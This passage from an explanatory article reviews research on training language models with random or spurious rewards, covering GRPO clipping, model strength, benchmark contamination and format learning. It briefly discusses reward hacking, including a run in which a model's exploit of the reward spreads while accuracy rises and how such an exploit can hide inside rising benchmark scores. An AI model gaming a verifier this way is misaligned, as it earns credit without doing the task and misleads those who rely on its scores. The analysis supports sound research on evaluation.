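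A random reward that accepts half of all wrong answers gives the model no exploit to learn, because no way of answering makes acceptance more likely. These results therefore do not show that the gains from random rewards came from gaming. Accepted errors also become rarer as accuracy rises. On the model's MATH-500 answers, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from about 25% at the start to 15% at the end. The random-reward runs instead undermine the assumption that accuracy rose because of information in the reward. The run that rewarded "python" is the one that shows an exploit spreading while accuracy improves.

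Ground-truth rewards still produced the highest accuracy on MATH-500 and both AIME exams, so the results do not show that correct rewards are unnecessary. The advantage of ground-truth rewards was clearest on the exam that could not have been in any model's training data. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, 2026) reports that many of the surprising gains appear only when the model is already well suited to the task. On harder tasks, the models learned little from the unusual methods, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

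Researchers disagree about how much the experiments show about learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the starting model with better prompting, which requires no training, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers to check for this. Researchers also disagree about what causes the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test problems that Qwen had already seen, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the strength of the starting model.

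## Why a random reward can raise accuracy: clipping, model strength and unused ability

Under a coin-toss reward, every rollout has an expected advantage of zero, but the policy still changes. In any one group, some rollouts receive the reward by chance and become more probable, so each update moves the policy in a random direction. The puzzle is why many of these random updates together improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

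Researchers have proposed two explanations besides clipping and the strength of the starting model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorised answers. The other proposal is that training brings out ability the model had but seldom used.

### How clipping gives noise a direction

GRPO samples a batch of rollouts and often makes several updates from it. The policy changes with each update, so a token may have become more or less probable since the model wrote it. The ratio r measures this change:

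r = current probability of the token / its probability when the model wrote it

If A is the rollout's advantage, each token adds the following term to the objective that training maximises:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces r with the nearest limit when r leaves the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A token influences the update only where a small change in r would change the value of the term, which gives the following cases:

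| Ratio r | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Expected push under a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | No effect | Upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Lowers the probability | Downward |

The last column assumes that a rollout's coin toss is independent of how far its tokens have already moved, which is true when the earlier updates used other rollouts. Positive and negative advantages then cancel on average inside the band. Only positive advantages affect the update below the band, and only negative ones above it. With 16 rollouts per problem, the average size of an advantage is about 0.97, so the expected push outside the band is about 0.48 times the gradient of r, back towards the band.

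The push back towards the band affects very likely tokens differently from less likely ones. If a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it, its band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and its probability can leave the band on either side. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token can be pushed back up but never back down. The same is true of every token whose probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Over many updates, clipping should therefore favour what the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues suggest that in Qwen2.5-Math this includes the Python-style reasoning that tends to accompany correct answers.

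### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged each update to use all the sampled rollouts, and sampled fewer rollouts so that one update used them all. The last two methods work because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update after sampling, so clipping has no effect.

With clipping, the model's accuracy and its use of code both rose. The initial runs without clipping did not show the same increases within 650 steps. But when the researchers repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, the results varied widely, with some runs improving and others getting worse. A run can therefore improve without clipping, though clipping may make improvement more likely or more stable.

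In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues argue that clipping does not cause the gains. They trained the same model on the same problems with nearly the same settings, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation compares only sizes, not directions, so the ratio of 17 does not show that clipping is too weak to matter. Under a coin toss, the unclipped part changes sign at random and mostly cancels over time, while a bias would keep pointing the same way. After n independent updates, random steps add up to about √n times one step, and a constant bias adds up to n times one step. A bias 17 times smaller would therefore match the random part after about 17², or 289, updates.

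The experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. The team also narrowed the clipping band to ε = 0.15 and then 0.1, with six runs for each. At each setting, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 regardless of the band's width.

Chen and colleagues describe work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably produce gains and sometimes did harm. Oertell and colleagues used different training problems, a learning rate one fifth as large, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout, so the results are hard to compare directly.

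### More confident answers are not enough

In these experiments, clipping consistently lowers the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible answers. A policy with low entropy gives much the same answer each time. Other researchers have improved models by training them directly for low entropy, so clipping might raise accuracy indirectly, by making the model more confident.

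Chen and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B could raise accuracy whether entropy rose or fell. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. When they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME exams, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. Entropy also falls when a model becomes more certain of wrong answers, which does not make it better at mathematics.

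Chen and colleagues' theory explains why entropy can rise without clipping. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, with probabilities β and 1 − β. To a first approximation, random rewards lower its expected entropy when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it when the policy already strongly prefers one answer. Chen and colleagues estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems, and for 358 of them the theory predicts that entropy will rise.

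### Stronger models and misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues' own explanation starts from how many rollouts the model already gets right. For a group of G rollouts, n_c correct and n_w wrong, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before dividing by the standard deviation. With an exact verifier, the correct rollouts' rewards after the subtraction add up to n_c × n_w / G, which is the total credit they should receive.

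A coin toss misplaces some of this credit by rewarding f of the wrong rollouts and denying reward to g of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues call the credit that the correct rollouts lose the damage. Their definition simplifies to:

damage = (n_c × f + n_w × g) / G

On average, a fair coin rewards half of the wrong rollouts and denies reward to half of the correct ones, so:

expected damage = n_c × n_w / G

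variance of the damage = n_c × n_w / (4G)

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts rewarded, on average | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A model that gets 14 rollouts right loses less credit than one that gets 8 right, and its losses vary less. Chen and colleagues connect this with their observation that training runs smoothly for models with about 70% accuracy and fluctuates more for those near 50%.

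The formula supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it, though. It is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model with 4 correct rollouts as for one with 12. Greater strength reduces the damage only once the model gets more than half of its rollouts right. The expected damage also equals all the credit an exact verifier would have given, so on average the correct rollouts receive none. The model of misplaced rewards can explain why random rewards are less likely to harm a strong policy, but not why they would raise its accuracy.

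The experiments fit the idea that model strength matters. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards did not help ordinary Llama models. When Chen and colleagues used random rewards on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it improved. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before very large updates ruined the model at about step 150. Its accuracy on the AIME problems also rose early in training, as did that of the larger QwQ-32B. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B model, even though it belongs to the family whose earlier training data is under suspicion.

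Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains are not limited to Qwen-Math and do not come from test problems in the training data. The distilled Llama model is better evidence for the first claim than QwQ, which comes from the same developers as Qwen-Math. It is weaker evidence for the second claim, because Chen and colleagues write in one place that its base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, though they write elsewhere that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama family.

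### The same rollouts, two different learners

A stronger model writes better rollouts than a weaker one, and it may also respond differently to the same update. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences using two checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2. One came from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The other came from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with more curated data that includes arithmetic word problems.

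Each checkpoint generated four rollouts for each of 500 word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of rollouts, with the same coin tosses for each pair of learners and no clipping. They repeated this 16 times and tested the resulting models on 200 new problems generated from similar templates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Rollouts from | Checkpoint trained | Start | Median end | Mean end | Best end |
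|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 11.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 57.0 |

The best of the 16 runs in the second row did extremely well, but the median run ended below its starting score, so the best run is weak evidence of what usually happens.

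For each set of rollouts, both learners received coin-toss rewards for the same wrong answers and none for the same correct ones. Misplaced rewards therefore cannot explain why the mid-training checkpoint responded more strongly, and neither can clipping, so some property of the learner must matter.

Its effect on improvement is less certain. With the mid-training rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint gained an average of 10.7 points more than the other checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 19.0. With the pre-training rollouts, the difference was 3.9 points and the interval included zero. Only one of six planned comparisons passed a correction for multiple tests, and it concerned the size of the change regardless of direction.

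The results also depend on the scoring rule. The pre-training checkpoint often answered a problem and then invented another, and the scorer could pick up a number from the invented problem. When the researchers ignored everything after a new question began, this checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training one at 14.5%. Training then lowered the pre-training checkpoint's average score to below 30% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to nearly 40%. The two checkpoints still responded differently to training, but the one that improved now had the lower starting score.

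### Measuring what training can reach

Mao and colleagues call the property that differs between the checkpoints reachability: how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind and amount of training. For random rewards, they measure it as:

gain from random rewards = expected accuracy after training − accuracy before training

The expectation is an average over many runs, so it is estimated by the mean result rather than the best one. Picking the best run also reintroduces information about correctness, because researchers need the right answers to identify it.

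To see how this property develops, they trained 37 OLMo2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with random ones, this time using ordinary GRPO. Results from four checkpoints show the main pattern and its limits, with gains given in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Start | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best end, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pre-training | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
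| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |

Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards produced large gains but random rewards did not. During mid-training, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that a model first acquires the knowledge a task needs and only later can use it without being told which answers are right.

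A model's current score does not show which of these stages it has reached. Two pre-training checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% and the other 31.1%.

The last row of the table fits this account poorly. A further 8 billion tokens of mid-training turned an average gain of 26.8 points into a loss of 11.8. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. Of the 96 runs with random rewards at these checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or higher, and all 15 fell below 50% under a stricter scorer that also required the answer in the requested format. The models from the best runs gave many more correct numbers, but often not in that format.

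### Training on questions that make no sense

If random rewards bring out an existing ability, the training questions may matter mainly as a cue for it. Mao and colleagues tested this by changing the questions while training the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. Four of the five kinds of prompt kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a final number, and the fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. Before this training, the model scored about 20.5% on ordinary word problems. The table shows its scores on them afterward.

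| Training prompt | Runs | Mean | Median | Best | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and word problem | 32 | 14.0% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and word problem with its words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 14.3% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3% | 18.5% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 13.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
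| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on random tokens with the instruction could reach 68.5% on real problems, while no run without the instruction ended above 23%. A large gain therefore did not require a meaningful mathematics question, but the instruction seems to have been important. The comparison does not completely isolate the instruction's effect, because the researchers also chose the two sets of random tokens slightly differently.

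Although the best runs with the instruction and random tokens gained accuracy, mean accuracy fell by 3 points. There is good evidence that the instruction made training change accuracy by larger amounts, since half of these 32 runs moved by more than 10 points, up or down, and none of the runs without it did. The evidence that the instruction makes large gains more likely is weaker, because four such gains with it and none without it could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

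Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, showed the same contrast over eight runs of each kind, though its average rose. It started at about 44%. Its final scores ranged from 0 to 91.5% and averaged 50.8% with the instruction and random tokens, but stayed between 43% and 51% with random tokens alone. Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.5% and got worse on average with either prompt, although one run with the instruction reached 64%.

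Mao and colleagues also explain how steps with no average direction can change average accuracy. Suppose a model scores 20%, and a random update is equally likely to move it one way, to 35%, or the opposite way, to 15%. The average afterwards is 25%. For a small step of size δ in either direction along a smooth performance curve f, the average change is about:

½ × δ² × f″

Here f″ is the curvature, which is positive where performance rises faster in one direction than it falls in the opposite direction. The curvature depends on the model, and the directions of the random steps depend on both the model and the prompts. The result need not be positive, which fits the mixture of large gains and collapses. Accuracy on a fixed test moves in jumps, so the formula can guide intuition but does not predict scores.

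### How the explanations compare

The explanations make different predictions, and each has trouble with some of the results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Gains need clipping and go to behaviour that was already common | Some unclipped runs improved, and changing the width of the band did not change where successful runs ended |
| Model strength | Models that are usually right gain more and fluctuate less | OLMo2 gained 26.8 points on average from a start of 13.5%, and two learners responded differently to the same rollouts |
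| Unused ability | Models with the same score can respond differently, and cues for the task matter | Gains appeared and disappeared between neighbouring checkpoints |

Clipping has the least support as a general cause. In one set of 30 random-reward runs by Mao and colleagues, five runs gained more than 10 points even though no update contained a token outside the clipping band. Clipping may still have helped in the original Qwen2.5-Math runs, which used a different model and different settings.

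Unused ability fits the widest range of results, partly because it is a less specific explanation. If the only evidence that a model had unused ability is that it improved with training, then unused ability explains very little about the improvement. Mao and colleagues have not identified what changed inside OLMo2 during mid-training, and they allow that random rewards may simply teach a model a more reliable way of producing answers. Their supporting evidence is that a different kind of training, on worked solutions with the numbers hidden, also became effective late in OLMo2's development.

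Memorised answers could explain gains on older benchmarks, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues, but they are a poor explanation for gains on newly generated word problems. The gains may have more than one cause, and the main cause may differ between models.

All these explanations attribute the gain to something the model already had before training, whether a probable habit, a high rate of correct answers, a skill that the right cue can draw out, or an answer it had seen. Mao and colleagues prove that when the reward is a coin toss, the gain cannot come from information about correctness in the reward. If the verifier's verdict on every answer were reversed, the coin tosses would be the same, and so would every update and the final model. A gain in accuracy therefore need not come from what the reward measures.

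## Benchmark problems the model has already seen

If a model's earlier training included a test problem and its answer, the model may recall the answer instead of solving the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training text included the test problems or close copies. In task contamination, it included the benchmark's training problems, which have the same style as the test problems and require the same methods. A model trained on 10,000 school word problems may answer a new one by completing a familiar pattern.

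Chen and colleagues point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math list the MATH dataset among their training sources and acknowledge that the dataset's training and test problems are very similar. The model therefore had task contamination. It is still unclear whether it had also memorised the problems in MATH-500, and how much of its improvement from random rewards is due to recall.

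### How training can release a stored answer

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 looks low if the model had already memorised many of the answers. One possible reason is that a model can memorise a solution without reliably reproducing it. Suppose it gives each correct token of a memorised 400-token solution a probability of 0.99 when all the preceding tokens are correct. The chance of sampling the whole solution is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%. If training raises each probability to 0.999, the chance becomes 67%.

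Such an update needs no information about the answer, because it only has to make the model's likely outputs more likely, as clipping may do. Learning the expected format can have a similar effect if the model already recalls the answer but puts it where the grader does not check. The calculation overstates the difficulty, because a model can also reach a memorized answer through different wording.

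Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that recall depends heavily on confidence. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. When the models always chose the most likely token, ten copies or fewer made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped. Sampling at temperature 1 instead cut the accuracy of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen few copies. Accuracy fell most on problems with long solutions, since each extra token is another chance to stray from the memorised text.

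The models had memorized the problems' exact wording and numbers. When the researchers changed either one, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the level of models that had never seen the test. The memorizing models were too small to solve MATH problems except by recall, so the result does not show how a larger model combines recall with reasoning.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether reinforcement learning can restore memorization that seems lost. They continued the general training of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model and, for one version only, included each GSM8K test problem five times in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' advantage rose sharply after exposure but had almost disappeared by the end of this training.

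The researchers then trained both copies with GRPO on GSM8K's separate training problems. The contaminated models finished more than 2 points ahead on the test, and the gap reached 4 points in the smallest Qwen model. Both copies had the same reward and training problems, so the earlier exposure probably caused the gap, although the published error bars don't include variation between training runs.

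Some of that advantage was more than recall. After GRPO, the contaminated models also led on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems they had not seen, though by a smaller margin. Training on the test problems had apparently improved their performance on other problems too.

Further training does not always bring out solutions that a model has memorised. When Schaeffer and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train heavily contaminated models on MATH's training problems, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

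### Completing a problem from its opening words

Researchers outside a company usually cannot search its training data, so they look for signs of memorization in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues used a partial-prompt test. They showed a model the first part of each problem, let it continue with the most likely token at every step, and compared the continuation with the real ending. They also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer.

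One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B completed it as a different question, about divisors.

The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answers | Llama3.1-8B: exact completions |
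|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed many problems from three older benchmarks and none from the two that appeared after its release. On AIME 2024, it gave the correct answer to four of the 30 problems whether it saw the whole problem or only the first 40%. A problem cut off that early often lacks the information needed to solve it, so recall is the most natural explanation.

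Llama's rate of exact completions is a more useful comparison than its rate of correct answers, because continuing a text does not require mathematical skill. In this set-up, Llama answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly even when it saw them in full.

A model might also complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is easy to guess. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven newer or differently trained models on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. With 40% or 60% of each problem visible, no model completed any of them exactly. With 80% visible, the models completed 8.6%, partly because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n".

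The audit therefore does not undermine the 54.6% figure, but results from 80% prompts need more caution, as do looser measures that count a close match as a completion. By one such measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to remember 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. To remove predictable endings, Anand counted only problems that models from other families failed to complete closely. That left 11.4% of MATH-500 for this Qwen model, compared with at most 1.6% for the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

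### Newer models and hidden contamination

Wu and colleagues found signs of contamination in the Qwen3 family as well. These are the exact completion rates on MATH-500, again from the first 60% of each problem:

| Size | Base model | Model after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Larger base models completed more problems, and the post-trained models completed far fewer than the base models. A low completion rate after post-training is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the problems. Anand observed a similar drop in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed 2.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 54.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was built from. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may still benefit from what Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised, but no one has tested this directly yet.

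Other model families may also be contaminated. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for its reference model, Pythia-1.4B. These scores are not comparable with the completion rates above, and they cover a different Llama model. Still, they make it risky to assume that any Llama model is an uncontaminated control.

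A model can see a problem in training without memorising it. Anand searched OLMo2's public training data for a 25-word passage from each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found a match for 77 of 219 problems (35%). Yet in experiments by Shao and colleagues, OLMo2 improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards. Shorter passages that matched appeared a median of three times, which may be too few for the model to recall the problem. Contamination can explain a gain from random rewards only if the model remembers enough for training to make it easier to recall.

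### Random rewards on new arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues wanted to separate recall from mathematical strength. They reasoned that if Qwen2.5-Math gained from random rewards because it was strong at mathematics, it should also gain on problems it could not have seen.

They wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes of such numbers. To make an expression with a given number of steps, it takes two shorter expressions and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The generator produced 1,000 problems at each length from one step to 20. A five-step example is:

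45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A model almost never produces every digit of such an answer, so the usual all-or-nothing reward would give training very little to work with. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer.

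The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each set for training and 300 for validation. The outcome depended on the reward:

- **Correct rewards:** performance rose steadily and passed the best reward that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts.
- **Random rewards:** training was unstable. The small gains on five-step problems, which the team attributed to format learning, faded on ten-step problems.
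- **Inverted rewards:** performance collapsed quickly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment does show that this model's gains from random rewards do not extend to every task. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being uncontaminated. Long decimal arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a better method, whereas a MATH-500 problem may become easier when the model switches to Python-style reasoning. That switch could therefore raise accuracy on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation, even if the model had memorised neither.

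The reward on these problems also differs from MATH-500's all-or-nothing grading because it gives partial credit for close answers. In the five-step example, a policy that ignored the large fraction in the middle would answer 8586 and earn 0.9998. An answer of 8000 would still earn 0.47. The published curves show this reward, so they can rise because of better estimates as well as more correct answers. A closer comparison would use new problems like those in MATH-500 and grade them the same way.

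As a second piece of evidence, Wu and colleagues compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards, using a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving stored text, but any familiar way of solving the problems would also produce it. Two responses also have more opportunities to diverge when the calculation is long.

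### Searching for retrieval inside the model

If training with false rewards makes the model retrieve answers, the change should be visible in its internal workings. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan and colleagues looked for this change by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after such training. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

On MATH-500, the trained Qwen model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text of problem and answer together. Llama and OLMo2 became worse at both. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a sign of a shortcut from the problem to a memorised answer.

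To locate the shortcut, the researchers copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much accuracy this restored. The results pointed to the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer associated with stored facts. In the proposed circuit, layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval, and layers 21 and 22 adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

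The team then restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model. The table shows accuracy on the problems they had classed as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 50% |
| After training | 98% | 88% |
| After training, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| After training, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

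Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. Accuracy hardly changed on problems the model had solved both before and after training.

The team could also raise or lower performance without changing any weights, by strengthening or weakening the signals of ten selected neurons in a layer. In layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. The changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

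A more selective version of the intervention weakened neurons in layer 19 only when a detector flagged a problem as probably leaked. Of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly learned to answer, the detector flagged 79, and the intervention made the model fail 19. The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention never ran on those benchmarks and could not have changed their accuracy.

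These experiments show that a few layers contribute to the gain on older benchmarks. The evidence that they retrieve memorised answers is less secure, for several reasons:

- By definition, the original model had failed every leaked problem, yet it scored 78% on those from MATH-500 in the later test. Many were therefore problems it could already answer on another attempt.
- Yan and colleagues class MinervaMath as contaminated, and restoring layers 18 to 20 had its largest effect there. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that the model remembered that benchmark.
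- The method for selecting neurons favoured those that promote the correct answer. Strengthening them might help even if the model had never seen the problem, although the lack of a consistent effect on LiveMathBench counts against this.
- Most of the new successes, 109 of 128, survived the selective intervention. They may depend on memories elsewhere in the network, or on something other than memory.

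### How much of the gain contamination explains

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot explain their own results, because they trained on DeepScaleR. Its problems come from AMC, AIME and two other collections, none of which appears by name among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. But that list includes NuminaMath, which Wu and colleagues cite as the source of their AMC and AIME problems, so Qwen2.5-Math may have trained on the same problems through NuminaMath.

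Chen and colleagues' argument is also about the problems used in reinforcement learning, when the relevant ones are those in MATH-500. If a model has memorised MATH-500, recall can raise its score there whether or not it has seen the reinforcement learning problems. Chen and colleagues do not dispute the evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated.

In runs by Mao and colleagues, random rewards helped OLMo2 on newly generated problems, so leakage cannot be the only cause of such gains. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math remembers much of MATH-500, and its smaller gains on AIME 2025 fit the idea that memory contributed, but no experiment has yet established how much.

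Recall and a change of method may also work together. Wu and colleagues noticed that some of Qwen's recalled solutions contained Python code. If the model was trained on solutions in that form, switching to code could prompt it to recall the answer, as well as give it a better way to calculate it.

### Tests that a model cannot have memorised

There are three common ways to make a clean benchmark, or at least a cleaner one.

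The first is to use problems published after the model's training data ends. AIME 2026 took place in February 2026, so it is new to every model in Anand's study. Such a test has the style and difficulty of real competitions, but each AIME has only 30 problems. A test also becomes less useful as newer models are released. AIME 2025, for example, was new to Qwen2.5 but not necessarily to Qwen3. Even problems from a recent contest may not be entirely new, since the evaluation project MathArena found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

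Researchers can also generate problems with a program, as in RandomCalculation. This gives them as many new problems as they need and exact control over difficulty. But these problems cover a narrow range of tasks, so a gain or failure may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

A third method alters an existing benchmark. Rewording a problem tests whether the model depends on the exact text, and changing the numbers tests whether it has stored the answer. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* uses a version of GSM8K that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators, and every model's contamination score fell to 0.0% on it. Lower accuracy on altered problems is harder to interpret, because the changes may have made the problems more difficult. Testing an uncontaminated model on both versions can show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

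Contamination does not distort every benchmark. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a search of the public internet for its 272 university-level proof problems and reports no significant effect of contamination on any of the five models tested, though a small effect could have been missed. The benchmark grades whole proofs, so a remembered final answer would earn little credit.

None of these methods protects against a grader that shares the verifier's faults.

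### What recall does to the accuracy curve

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test problems. Its measured accuracy is then:

accuracy = c × m + (1 − c) × s

Here m is the model's accuracy on the memorised problems and s is its accuracy on the others. Only s measures how well the model solves new problems, but the curve plots accuracy on both sets combined.

Suppose a model has already seen 55% of a benchmark's problems. If training raises its accuracy on those problems from 60% to 95% while its accuracy on the rest stays at 37%, the benchmark score rises from about 50% to 69%, even though the model has become no better at solving new problems. The score would rise by about the same amount if accuracy on both groups had improved by 19 points.

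A rise in accuracy from recall alone is not an exploit in the sense used here, because the retrieved answers are correct and a perfect grader would accept them. But it is not evidence that the model has learned more mathematics, and it can conceal an exploit. In the same example, if an exploit lowered accuracy on new problems by 10 points, the benchmark score would still rise by about 15.

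## Format learning: gains that correct a low starting score

A model's score on held-out problems can also rise without the model solving more of them. A grader gives credit only for answers it can find and interpret, so a model that formats its answers badly starts with a score below its real ability. Training that improves the formatting raises the score towards that ability.

Suppose a model solves 65% of the problems in a test, but the grader can extract only 75% of those correct answers. The model scores 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%. If it learns to present every answer properly, its score rises to 65%, a gain of 16 points with no new mathematics. In general, if the grader accepts no wrong answers:

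measured accuracy = share of problems solved × share of correct answers that the grader can read

The accuracy curve shows only the product of two rates: the share of problems the model solves and the share of those solutions it presents in the required format. Accuracy can therefore rise even while the model gets worse at mathematics. If training cut the share of problems solved from 65% to 57% but raised the share presented correctly from about 75% to 100%, the score would still rise from 49% to 57%.

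### How correct answers go unread

A model can lose credit for problems it is able to solve in several ways:

- **No box.** The model states the right answer in a sentence, but the grader reads only what is in the box.
- **An unsuitable template.** A template is fixed text that surrounds each question, such as a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. If the model saw little text of this kind in earlier training, it may continue the text without answering, or answer less well.
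- **Repetition.** The model repeats itself until it runs out of space. Shao and colleagues' reward against repetition gave 0 to any response that contained the same string more than ten times.
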